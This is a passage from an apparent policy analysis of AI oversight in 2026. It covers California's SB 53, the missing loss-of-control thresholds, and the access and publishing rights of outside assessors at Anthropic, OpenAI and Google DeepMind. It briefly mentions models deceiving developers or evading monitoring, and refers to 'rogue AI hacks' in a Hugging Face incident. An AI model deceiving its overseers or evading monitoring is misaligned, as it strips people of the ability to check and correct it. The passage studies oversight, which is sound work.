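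That reply is reasonable for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the levels in the two frameworks nearly match. A reader who knows Astra is Critical for cyberattacks can infer it is in tier 3. The reply is less reasonable for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework covers one cause of that risk, AI that improves itself, but has no threshold for a model's ability to deceive its developers or evade monitoring. SB 53 requires a company to publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework, so the missing loss-of-control results are the strongest part of the complaint.

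*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, considered this a mistake. Most of the act's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing too. OpenAI had lobbied against the original bill a year earlier.

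California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation anyway. He served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena can uncover internal records that a watchdog never sees, which may help enforce the policies more than the penalties do.

### Assessors inside the companies

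Outside assessors can look for problems before anyone files a complaint. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, reports that the company had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. This is a clear improvement on its earlier arrangement for an outside review of misalignment risk, in which it could veto publication. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

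OpenAI followed in November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

| Outside assessors | May see | May publish | May block |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Reports that Anthropic can't veto, with narrow redactions | Nothing |
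| Formal reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Almost all of the report | Criticism of the report and of Anthropic's conduct, without confidential details | Nothing |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Material within each agreed scope | Independent reports, subject to redactions and requested delays | Nothing |
| Experts whom Google DeepMind consults | Set case by case | No general right in its framework | Nothing |

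None of the outside assessors can stop a launch, so their influence depends on what they can reveal and when. If OpenAI asked for a two-month delay in disclosure and the assessor agreed, customers might use a model for weeks before learning of a serious flaw. METR's broader access at Anthropic makes it more likely to notice something that nobody thought to include in an agreed scope. OpenAI, however, chose four organizations, so it depends less on one group's methods.

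Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The METR staff have similar daily access but lack the examiners' authority. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and their agency can order changes, whereas no law requires Anthropic to renew the agreement under which METR works there.

SB 53's whistleblower protections probably don't cover these assessors either, because the protections apply to a developer's own employees and METR's staff work for METR. An Anthropic safety researcher who found a breach of the compliance framework could report it to the Attorney General despite a confidentiality agreement. A METR assessor who found the same breach might be able to report it only if the contract allowed it.

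Google DeepMind offers outside assessors the least in writing and gives them no general right to see internal evidence or publish their conclusions. The law may require more outside scrutiny than the policy does. SB 53 requires Google to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. The European Code generally requires independent evaluations unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

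Anthropic's promised annual audit covers the RSP, which is voluntary. The compliance framework is legally binding, but SB 53 does not require an independent audit of it, because legislators removed that requirement before passing the act.
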